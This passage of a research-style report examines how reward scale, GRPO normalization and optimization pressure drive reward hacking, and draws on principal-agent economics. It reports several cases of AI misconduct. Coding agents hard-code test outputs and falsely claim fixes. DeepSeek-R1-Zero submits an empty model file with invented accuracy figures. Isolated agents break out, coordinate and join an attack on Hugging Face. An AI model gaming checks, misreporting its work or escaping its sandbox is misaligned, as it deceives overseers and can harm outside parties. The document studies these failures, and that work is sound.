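| Three times as large | 3 | 20 | 69% |
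| Five times as large | 5 | 148 | 94% |

Only the gap between the two rewards matters here. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, and widening the gap to 3 without scaling anything else also gives 69%.

A larger reward for passing tests can increase both honest work and gaming. Suppose the agent repairs the weekday function properly in 10% of attempts, hard-codes the test dates in 10% and fails in 80%. Both kinds of pass receive a reward of 1, a failure receives 0, and β is 1. Under the best policy, about 20% of attempts are repairs and 20% are hard-coded. If the reward for a pass is 3, each rises to about 42%. The ratio stays at one to one for any reward size because both kinds of pass receive the same reward. In a real training run, one might still become more common than the other by chance, since training uses only a limited sample of attempts.

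The reward scale can also change by accident. Kim and Barke study training in which developers give a model hints so that it succeeds more often. If the hints make every successful attempt four times as likely, and the program updates the model as if it had worked without them, the effect is the same as multiplying the rewards by four while leaving the KL penalty unchanged.

Kim and Barke simulated this with factors from 1/16 to 64, on a task simple enough that they could calculate each update exactly. When the factor was above 1, the developer's intended objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell, while the distorted objective kept rising. When it was below 1, the reward leveled off early because the penalty was too strong. Changing the learning rate cannot correct either problem. However, the runs with larger factors earned more raw reward, so a developer who cares little about staying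 close to the starting model might prefer them.

Repeated training can have the same effect as scaling up the reward. Some developers stop partway, make the current model the new starting point for the penalty, and train again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each round reaches its best policy, *k* rounds multiply the starting probabilities by exp(*kr*/β). Three rounds would bring the gamed answer in the table to 69% without any change in the rewards. In the paper's experiments, however, resetting the starting point achieved more of what the developers actually wanted than lowering β did, so methods with the same theoretical best policy can evidently produce different models.

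The exponential formula applies only when there is a KL penalty. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, cite recent work in which dropping this penalty sped up training and improved results on tasks with checkable answers. Without the penalty, the scale of the reward again does not affect which policy is best.

### Why GRPO cancels the scale

Many developers now train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The program collects a group of attempts at the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

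advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

It then makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their average. If every reward grows tenfold, so does the spread, and the factor cancels:

| Rewards of four attempts | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage of the first | Advantage of the others |
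|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 4.33 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Some programs use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5, but the factor still cancels. Programs also add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, which has a noticeable effect only when the rewards are almost identical.

If the program applies a KL penalty separately, after calculating the advantages, multiplying the rewards still has no effect. The advantages remain 1.73 and −0.58, whatever the size of the original rewards. To let the model move further from its starting point, the developer has to lower β, the penalty's coefficient.

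When a group contains only two levels of reward, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the advantages GRPO computes. Suppose one agent falsely reports success and earns 1, while three admit failure and earn 0.2 each. The advantages are 1.73 for the false report and −0.58 for each admission. If the developer raises the reward for admitting failure to 0.9, the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1, but the advantages stay the same.

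The gap between rewards matters again when a group has a third reward level. For example, a group might contain one false report that earns 1, one honest admission, and two unreadable reports that earn 0. If the admission earns 0.2, its advantage is −0.24, so training makes it less likely. If it earns 0.9, its advantage is 0.89, close to the false report's 1.10. The effect of raising the reward for honesty therefore depends on what else the model produces in the group.

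Dividing by the spread also changes which prompts matter most. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with rewards of 0 and 1, it makes GRPO maximize the average of 2 arcsin √*p* instead of the average solve rate *p*. Raising a prompt's solve rate from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

A rare success on a hard prompt is therefore strongly reinforced, however the agent achieved it. If one attempt in eight passes the tests, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 for each pass when four in eight succeed. When a bug is too hard for the agent to fix, the agent may well have got its one pass by hard-coding the expected outputs.

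Ge and colleagues offer a reason to divide anyway. In their analysis, prompts whose rewards vary little can tolerate larger steps, so dividing works like setting a separate step size for each prompt. Dividing improved results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically detectable difference for one with 7 billion.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because dividing amplifies noise when rewards can take many values. If a reward model scores four equally good letters 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50, the division makes these small differences count as much as the difference between passing and failing. Without it, the advantages grow with the rewards, so the reward scale again acts like a step size.

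### Adding several rewards

Developers often reward several things at once, such as passing tests, following a format and keeping answers short. They usually add up the rewards, and GRPO normalizes the total. Multiplying all of them by ten still has no effect, but multiplying only one changes its importance relative to the others.

Suppose passing the tests earns 10, and a separate reward for an honest report is worth either 1 or 10. Four attempts at the weekday function cover every combination:

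| Attempt | Total if honesty is worth 1 | Advantage | Total if honesty is worth 10 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, honest report | 11 | 1.09 | 20 | 1.41 |
| Passes, false report | 10 | 0.90 | 10 | 0 |
| Fails, honest report | 1 | −0.90 | 10 | 0 |
| Fails, false report | 0 | −1.09 | 0 | −1.41 |

When honesty is worth 1, training encourages an agent to pass by hard-coding and then claim a real fix, and discourages it from admitting failure. When honesty is worth 10, training favors neither behavior over the other.

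The largest reward also dominates GRPO's divisor, which is the square root of the total reward's variance. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows that this variance equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of the separate rewards. In the paper's example with three rewards, the first two rise and fall almost together, while the third is only weakly related to them but varies over a much larger range. The third alone makes up 91.1% of the sum. In the weekday example with honesty worth 1, the test reward makes up 99%.

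Hu and colleagues replace the covariances with correlations, which do not depend on the size of each reward. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way solved 24.1% of a set of programming problems on the first try, compared with 15.8% under GRPO. The average gain over four sets of problems ranged from 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on model size.

All attempts in a group share the same divisor, so replacing it changes the strength of the whole group's update but not the order of the attempts. The change therefore does not make a small reward more important than its designer intended. It also makes the advantages depend on the overall scale of the rewards again. If every reward grows tenfold, the correlations stay the same, so the advantages also grow tenfold.

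Adding a reward can also affect behavior that it does not measure. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO on a reward model's scores minus a length penalty. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

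### How a tiny bonus can take over

A very small component of the reward can dominate when the main reward doesn't vary. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores by typing commands. An agent earned 10 for completing its chore and 0 for failing. Wang added a bonus for predicting what the agent would see after its next command, a common way to give a model more feedback when successes are rare. The bonus for each step was the improvement in the prediction score since the previous step, multiplied by 0.1. The bonuses could total at most 0.1 per attempt, or 1% of the reward for success.

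When one attempt in a group succeeds, a bonus of 0.1 hardly matters. Rewards of 10, 0.1, 0 and 0 give advantages of 1.73, −0.56, −0.59 and −0.59. When all four attempts fail, the rewards might be 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, which give an advantage of 1.73 for the attempt with the bonus and −0.58 for each of the others. That attempt is reinforced as strongly as a real success would be. A bonus of 0.01 would have the same effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the coefficient.

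The stretching was even stronger in Wang's program because it normalized individual steps, pooling up to about 200 of them from four attempts. In groups where every attempt failed, advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

The agents learned to seek out predictable situations. Familiar places are easy to predict but rarely help to finish a chore, so successes became less common. More groups then failed completely, which gave the bonus even more influence. By the end, the agents predicted their next observation perfectly, used all 50 permitted steps and completed no chores. Wang compares this to the "dark room" puzzle in theories of the brain, about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't just stay in a dark room.

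All eleven runs that kept both the bonus and GRPO's usual division collapsed, across three sizes of model. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, success ended at 0% or 1%. Wang then changed parts of the method for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Version | Success near the end of training |
|---|---|
| No bonus, usual GRPO | 49.5% |
| Bonus, usual GRPO | 1.0% |
| Bonus, no division by the spread | 51.6% |
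| No bonus, no division by the spread | 52.6% |
| Bonus, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Bonus normalized separately from the main reward | 31.2% |
| Random bonus with the same spread, usual GRPO | 23.4% |

The second and third rows differ only in the division, so they are good evidence that the division caused the collapse. Once it was removed, the agents did about as well without the bonus as with it. The random bonus lowered success but didn't cause a complete collapse, which suggests that a complete collapse happens only when the agent can learn to collect the bonus.

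Once an agent had collapsed, neither 120 more training steps nor a switch to the version without division restored its performance. Gradually lowering the coefficient to zero did not prevent the collapse, which began while the coefficient was still about 0.07. Removing the bonus before performance started to fall left the success rate at 40.1%.

Most versions ran only once, with about a quarter of the training used in published work, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Small reward components are also often harmless. Every version, including those that worked well, had a 0.1 penalty for invalid commands, which GRPO amplified in the same way. An agent can avoid invalid commands while doing its chore, but staying somewhere predictable leads it away from the chore.

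### Normalizing each reward separately

One way to keep a large reward from dominating a small one is to normalize each reward separately and then add the results. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this to solve a different problem, which is that GRPO can give a partial success the same advantage as a full one. Suppose a prompt has two attempts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one attempt earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second attempt earns both rewards, the advantages are the same. Normalizing the rewards separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so a full success gets a larger advantage than a partial one.

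In an experiment on calling software tools, this raised a small model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without the division, which had worked for Wang's agents. Here the model never learned the required format, and 0% of its answers followed it. Neither method is safe for every mixture of rewards.

Normalizing each reward separately changes the weights the designer chose. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that a weight *w* on a normalized reward acts like a weight of *w*/σ on the original one, where σ is that reward's standard deviation. Suppose a designer gives equal weight to the share of tests passed and to a score for tone. If the standard deviation within a group is 0.4 for the test scores and 0.02 for the tone scores, an extra point of tone counts twenty times as much as an extra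 point on the tests. The distortion is small for rewards that are always 0 or 1. With four attempts, their standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all the rewards are equal.

Rewards that rise and fall together cause another distortion, because the program counts what they share more than once. A designer who rewards format, length and structure may be rewarding one habit three times. Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove the overlap, but their correction can turn a reward into a penalty. With weights of 1 and 0.3, the second reward becomes a penalty when its correlation with the first exceeds 0.55. In one mathematics experiment, the two rewards were almost identical, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

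Even a weight that works as intended may have little effect if one goal is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers to mathematics problems and for keeping within 4,000 tokens. The model learned to be brief within about 100 steps, while its accuracy at first declined. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often it exceeded the limit. The model clearly wrote more long answers only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

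Rewarding brevity only when the answer was also correct worked better. On problems from a difficult competition, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The same rule would be a poor choice for honesty, because an agent that earned its honesty reward only after passing the tests would gain nothing by admitting failure.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead lowers the weight of each reward as its average approaches the maximum, so that a nearly perfect format score stops competing with accuracy. Accuracy was higher than with separate normalization alone in 12 of 15 comparisons. Li and colleagues avoid the question of relative scale by multiplying a quality score by a diversity score. If either score grows tenfold, so does the product, and the balance between the two does not change.

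### The parallel with lying costs

In the model of lying costs, a larger stake makes more people lie only if their costs do not grow with it. The KL penalty works in the same way. Under the best policy, the gamed answer that starts at 10% becomes more common than the honest one when

*k* × reward gap > β × ln 9,

where the 9 comes from the starting odds of nine to one against it. The left side is the gain from gaming, and the right side, about 2.2 when β is 1, acts as the price. Across many prompts with different starting odds, a larger *k* pushes more of them past their price, just as a larger stake tempts more people whose lying costs differ. If the developer multiplies β by *k* as well, both sides grow together and nothing changes. Where scale matters for another reason, the quantity that stays fixed is usually the step size or another reward.

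Unlike an aversion to lying, which discourages only lies, a KL penalty discourages any change from the starting model, including a change toward honesty. Suppose the starting model files false reports 90% of the time, and a better grader gives honest reports 1 more point of reward than false ones. With a KL coefficient β of 1, honest reports rise only from 10% to 23%. Tripling the rewards would raise them to 69%, so in this case a larger reward makes the model more honest.

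## Specification gaming and optimization pressure

A larger reward for passing tests also encourages shortcuts that the tests fail to catch. Economists studied this problem long before AI developers faced it, using models in which employers can measure only part of a worker's job.

### Paying for the measurable part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use teachers' pay to illustrate the problem. A school can test pupils' basic skills, but it can't easily measure whether a teacher encourages curiosity or creative thinking. If it pays teachers for test scores, they may work harder but also neglect what the tests leave out.

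In the model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task, and effort has a personal cost. When two tasks compete for the same time and attention, an extra hour on one makes the next hour on the other more costly. Stronger pay for the measured task therefore draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If the measure contains no random error, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

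*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *s*,

where *B*₁ is what the employer gains from one more unit of measured work, *B*₂ is the same for unmeasured work, and *s* is how many units of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. If both kinds of work are worth 1 and *s* is one half, the best rate is 0.5. If *s* is 1, the worker gives up as much as she adds, and the best rate is zero. The tasks can also help each other, as when a pupil who reads fluently has more attention left for ideas. If *s* is −0.5, the best rate is 1.5, which is more than the measured work is worth by itself.

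Holmstrom and Milgrom use a similar argument to explain why home repair contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though the completion date is easy to check. The homeowner also wants care and good advice, which nobody can measure. If a careless job is worthless and speed and care draw on the same attention, any bonus for speed moves all of the builder's attention to speed, so a fixed price is better. The argument assumes that the builder does some careful work without a bonus. The bonus does harm by diverting attention, even if the builder still takes pride in the work.

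### Teachers who cheated on tests

A worker can also improve the measure without doing the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her classes the answers to statewide tests to raise her performance rating.

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated how common such cheating was in Chicago's public schools, using every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on a standardized test between 1993 and 2000. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and then stalled, and for unlikely patterns of answers, such as many weak pupils giving identical answers to a run of hard questions. These two signs are nearly unrelated in honest classes, so finding both is good evidence of cheating. By this method, teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of classes each year. The data don't show whether they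 changed the answer sheets, gave out answers during the test or taught the questions beforehand.

In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their method by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that prevented cheating:

| Classes | Gain in reading since 2001, original test | Gain in reading since 2001, retest | Gain in math, original test | Gain in math, retest |
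|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All classes in the city | 14.3 | no retest | 16.9 | no retest |

The suspected cheaters' unusual gains disappeared on the retest, while the classes that seemed to have good teachers kept most or all of theirs. The original scores alone would have made both groups look successful.

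The stakes rose in 1996, when the city began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Around the same time, it stopped promoting pupils in three grades who scored below a minimum. Across all classes, the rise in cheating was too small to distinguish from chance. But in classes whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, cheating on a given test rose by 0.43 percentage points after the probation policy and by about 0.65 points after the promotion policy. The average rate was only 1.1% under the strict definition Jacob and Levitt used here. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change.

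This pattern makes sense because the reforms threatened schools and pupils below a cutoff and offered little to those safely above it. A test suite that gives a reward of 1 for a full pass and 0 for anything less creates a similar cutoff. Cheating was also more common where it was easier. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat, and classes that combined several grades, where cheating would have required two sets of answers, were 65% less likely to show signs of it. Chicago did not assign its policies at random, so another change that affected weak schools in those years could account for part of the rise.

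### The multitask model applied to AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort, such as computation, among several aspects of its work, but the evaluation covers only some of them. Part of the agent's behavior follows the evaluation, and the rest follows what the designer really wants. If λ is the share that follows the evaluation, *r* the reward weight on a measured task and *w* the task's true value, the agent acts as if the task were worth

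λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation measures it, and (1 − λ)*w* if it does not.

Suppose two tasks each have a true value of 1, but the evaluation measures only one of them. In the weekday example, these could be passing the tests and writing code that others can maintain. Let λ be one half and the effort budget be 1, and let each task produce the square root of the effort it receives, so returns diminish. At a reward weight of 1, the agent acts as if the measured task were worth 1 and the other 0.5. With square-root returns, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these numbers, or 1 to 0.25.

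| Reward weight on the measured task | Effort on the measured task | Effort on the unmeasured task | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 1.34 |
| 3 | 94% | 6% | 1.21 |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 1.09 |

The best possible total is 1.41, and every increase in the reward moves the agent's total further below it. Performance on the measured task improves each time, so a developer who watched only the test results would think the larger reward was working.

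Much of this result depends on the fixed budget, which rules out the main benefit of a larger reward, extra effort. Suppose instead that the agent can work more, with a disutility that grows with the square of its total effort, and supplies one unit of effort when the reward weight is 1. Raising the weight to 3 then increases total effort by about 50%. The unmeasured task still loses more than half of its effort, but total value rises from 1.34 to 1.49, before subtracting the disutility of the added work. Reasoning models can write more before they answer, so a fixed budget describes them well only when they are already at their limit.

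The share λ matters just as much, and Wang and Huang assume it rather than derive it from how training works. If λ is 0.1, raising the reward weight from 1 to 3 lowers the total value only from 1.41 to 1.40. They propose to estimate λ by comparing an agent's behavior with and without evaluation. But training can leave habits that persist without evaluation. The coding models in Gui's experiment, for example, searched for leaked answers where there were none. An agent with such habits would behave the same in both conditions, and researchers using this estimate would wrongly conclude that evaluation had no influence on it.

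Wang and Huang prove that an optimized agent neglects unmeasured aspects of its work to some degree, which is a weaker result than their claim that reward hacking is inevitable under any incomplete evaluation. The neglect shrinks when effort on one aspect also improves another, as careful reasoning may improve both accuracy and clarity. Another of their results, that a measured task receives too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true value, fails in the two-task example. At a reward weight of 0.5, the measured task gets 69% of the effort, well above the ideal 50%, because the unmeasured task earns no reward.

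They also argue that agents with more tools will game more. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools give 55 things to check, counting each tool and each pair, and 20 tools give 210, so a checking budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools falls behind. They think a single test of the final result would not help, because it gives the agent only one number. This argument is unconvincing, because the designer's own goal in the model is also one number, and a score that matched it would cause no distortion. The difficulty is building such a score. Their prediction about tools is easy to test by giving one model more tools and measuring the quality of work that the evaluation ignores, but they have not run the experiment.

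### More pressure without a larger reward

Developers can increase optimization pressure, the push toward high measured reward, without changing any rewards. They can train for more steps, weaken the KL penalty or search through more outputs. Scaling up the rewards also increases the pressure if the KL penalty stays fixed, as the exponential formula for the best policy implies.

The clearest case is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a program draws *n* answers from a model, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model's weights. Drawing more answers can change which one is kept, because a new answer may score higher than the others. Multiplying every score by ten has no effect, because the same answer still ranks first. Widening the gap between a gamed answer and an honest one also has no effect, as long as their order stays the same.

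Suppose a coding agent writes many versions of a function, and a grader gives them scores that are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An honest version's score equals its true quality, but the versions with the top tenth of scores are all gamed and have a true quality of 0.

| Versions drawn | Chance that the chosen one is gamed | Average score of the chosen one | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
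| 1 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 96% | 0.97 | 0.04 |

The grader is right about nine versions in ten, and its mistakes hardly matter when the program draws only one. Drawing more versions and keeping the one with the highest score helps at first, because it mostly replaces poor honest versions with better ones. True quality peaks when the program draws three versions and collapses when it draws more, while the measured score keeps rising.

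### The curve that rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this pattern in language models. Others had often seen it, but measuring it required far more human judgments than anyone could afford. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the truth. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n*, and tracked both its proxy score and its gold score.

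The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, written *d*, as a measure of distance. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed

gold score = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*),

where *a* describes the early gains, *b* describes how quickly they fade, and a score of 0 is the starting model's average. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, for example, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at a distance of 2 and returns to zero at a distance of 4. Reaching the peak takes about 150 answers per prompt, but reaching zero takes about 24 million, because distance grows very slowly with the number of answers.

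Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the scores for up to 60,000. Proxy reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons led to higher peak scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

A larger language model did not overoptimize more. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This counts against the idea that more capable models always exploit a given reward model more, though the evidence comes from two sizes of an old model that wrote single answers and had no files or tests to tamper with.

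The experiment also separates optimization pressure from reward scale. Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their runs, so scaling the proxy's scores up or down would not have changed which policy was best. They rescaled the scores afterwards to make the proxies comparable, and noted that this could not affect best-of-*n* and probably did not affect reinforcement learning, because the Adam optimizer cancels a constant factor. The gold scores therefore fell because of further optimization against the same rewards.

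The proxy fails at high scores partly because, as Wang and colleagues note, strong optimization leads to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained to score. Best-of-*n* also has a purely statistical problem, known in auctions as the winner's curse. The highest-scoring answer tends to be one the grader overrated, just as the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

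Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under best-of-*n*, true quality changes direction at most once as *n* grows. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call their theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, but it also allows for steady improvement.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true reward. In some cases they deliberately made a quarter of the training labels wrong. They then used each small model to choose among up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some small models, the true reward of the chosen answers rose and then fell as the number of answers to choose from grew. Other small models' scores differed so much from the larger model's that it was best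 not to use them to select answers at all.

Because the curve turns at most once, a developer can find the best number of answers by measuring true quality on a sample and stopping at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer method that picks an answer at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. Reward scale affects this method, since multiplying the scores by ten makes the top answer much more likely to be picked. Both methods need some trustworthy measurements of quality, which a developer with a poor proxy lacks.

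### What a KL penalty prevents

Gao and colleagues found that penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point helped less than one might expect. When they varied the penalty, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. They warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading probability over many outputs. They trained three Pythia models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize texts, and had GPT-4o mini compare the results with reference summaries. At a learning rate where training with a KL penalty worked well, all three models quickly overoptimized, whatever the size of the bonus. The smallest and largest models trained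 stably at a tenth of that rate, but the middle one still overoptimized at both a tenth and a twentieth.

The bonus did not keep the stable runs stable. The smallest model did about as well without it, so slow training alone could be enough to avoid the decline. Çağatan and Akgün point out that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus does not pull it back because it gives higher rewards for outputs to which the policy assigns low probability.

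Çağatan and Akgün's results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, because a penalty that only keeps a policy close to its starting point can still prevent a collapse if the unpenalized run would have gone well past the peak. The two sets of results differ on whether one safe distance suits all models. Gao and colleagues' two models peaked at nearly the same divergence, but Çağatan and Akgün's mid-sized model overoptimized at divergences where their smallest did not. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once, so part of this difference may be due to chance.

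### Exploits after reinforcement learning

A model can game a reward model's score only through the text of its answer, but an agent with tools can also, for example, edit the tests or find the answers in a neighboring folder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models realistic jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. An honest solution was always possible, but shortcuts were available too. The prompts did not mention cheating or monitoring. A program checked the work against hidden data and separately recorded whether the agent had used an exploit.

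In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, it described this as a sensible way to save time. Agents whose reasoning was visible explicitly justified 72% of their exploits.

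The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same pretrained model. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating example answers, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four kinds of job. R1-Zero also completed slightly more of the work correctly (81.2% compared with 77.8%).

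This gap is far too large to be chance, but it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges. R1-Zero also lacked V3's training on example answers, which taught V3 to behave like an assistant and may have suppressed exploits. Other companies' models show the same tendency, with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.9% and its reasoning model o3 at 11.8%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were also trained with reinforcement learning, used no exploits in the standard jobs. The amount of optimization pressure evidently matters less than which behavior was rewarded and what other training the model received. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

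Making tasks harder increased gaming, even though training and reward stayed the same. Thaman added data, decoys and tighter limits to each task but left the available shortcuts as they were. The typical honest solution then took 23 tool calls instead of 12, so honest work required more effort relative to cheating. Exploit rates rose in every model, from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

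An incident in July 2026 shows how far gaming can go when honest work cannot succeed. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. The independent evaluator METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. Wang and Huang had conjectured a few months earlier that sufficiently capable agents would begin to work against the evaluation itself, though they expected capability to cause this, not broken tasks. METR did not examine earlier incidents in training, and nobody varied the size of a reward, so the case is evidence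 about goals and opportunities rather than reward size.

### When more pressure improves the work

More pressure does not have to end in decline. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus random noise that has nothing to do with the quality, and both follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

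extra points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but true quality never falls, however hard the developer optimizes. The decline in their experiments must therefore have had another cause, such as noise that produces occasional huge errors, or flaws that a policy can learn to exploit.

The effect of stronger selection depends on where the gamed outputs rank. In the coding agent example, a tenth of the versions were gamed and received the highest scores. If the grader caught them and gave them the lowest scores instead, drawing three versions would raise average true quality from 0.41 to 0.65, and drawing ten would raise it to 0.81. The agent would write just as many gamed versions, but stronger selection would remove them.

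Thaman tested a practical way to improve the ranking by making the exploits harder to carry out. The changes included protecting the files used for scoring, limiting what agents could read and verifying each step of the work. Averaged over all models, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of jobs completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The agents evidently did not need the exploits to do the work. However, Thaman measured finished models and did not train any in the protected environment. Further training there might improve their honest work or teach them to find the remaining gaps.

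Better data can postpone the decline for learned reward models, but nobody yet knows by how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train their proxies but did not find a formula for its effect, and that earlier research has often taken the proxy as given. A developer who doubles the number of comparisons therefore has no established rule for how much further they can safely train.

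## How training on reward changes a model's honesty

Training can teach a model to game a test without teaching it to lie, or the reverse. Which of these a larger reward encourages depends on how rewards affect the model. If a model comes to want rewards as a worker wants wages, a larger reward for claiming success will tempt it more strongly to lie. But a reward may simply strengthen the behavior that earned it, whether or not the model wants anything.

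### Reward as reinforcement

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Turner (2022) for the point that a model can reliably earn high rewards without any concept of reward. Turner notes that a reward affects the model only through the update that follows an output. That update makes the output more likely and strengthens the habits and reasoning that led to it, so thoughts about reward grow stronger only if they helped produce the output.

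Suppose the agent in the weekday example passes the tests twice. In one attempt it reasoned about the leap-year rule, and in the other it reasoned about which dates the tests would probably check. Training strengthens both lines of reasoning, and neither needs to include a wish for a high score.

Training keeps the policies that earn the most reward, but it need not eventually produce a model that wants reward, because it also favors wanting anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns a reward only for finishing a task, training favors a wish to finish the task as strongly as a wish for the reward. Evolution similarly produced people who want food, company and comfort, which tended to go along with leaving descendants, rather than people who care about little except leaving descendants.

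On this view, making a reward ten times larger doesn't make a model ten times more inclined to cheat, because the model can't respond to the size of a reward it has no information about. A larger reward can make the training update larger, but not if the training method cancels the reward's scale, as GRPO does. The argument applies equally to good behavior, because rewarding a model for admitting failure strengthens its habit of doing so.

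The weakest premise, at least for language models, is that thoughts about reward are rare when training on reward begins. These models have by then been trained on a lot of text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning. Turner accepted in 2025 that this text could supply such thoughts early on, and that training on reward might then strengthen them. The argument therefore shows that a model need not come to pursue reward, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model does.

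### How unrewarded traits spread

Rewarding only correct answers can still change how honest a model is. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, compare this to breeding animals. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Similarly, a trait can spread in a model if it tends to appear in the outputs that training makes more likely.

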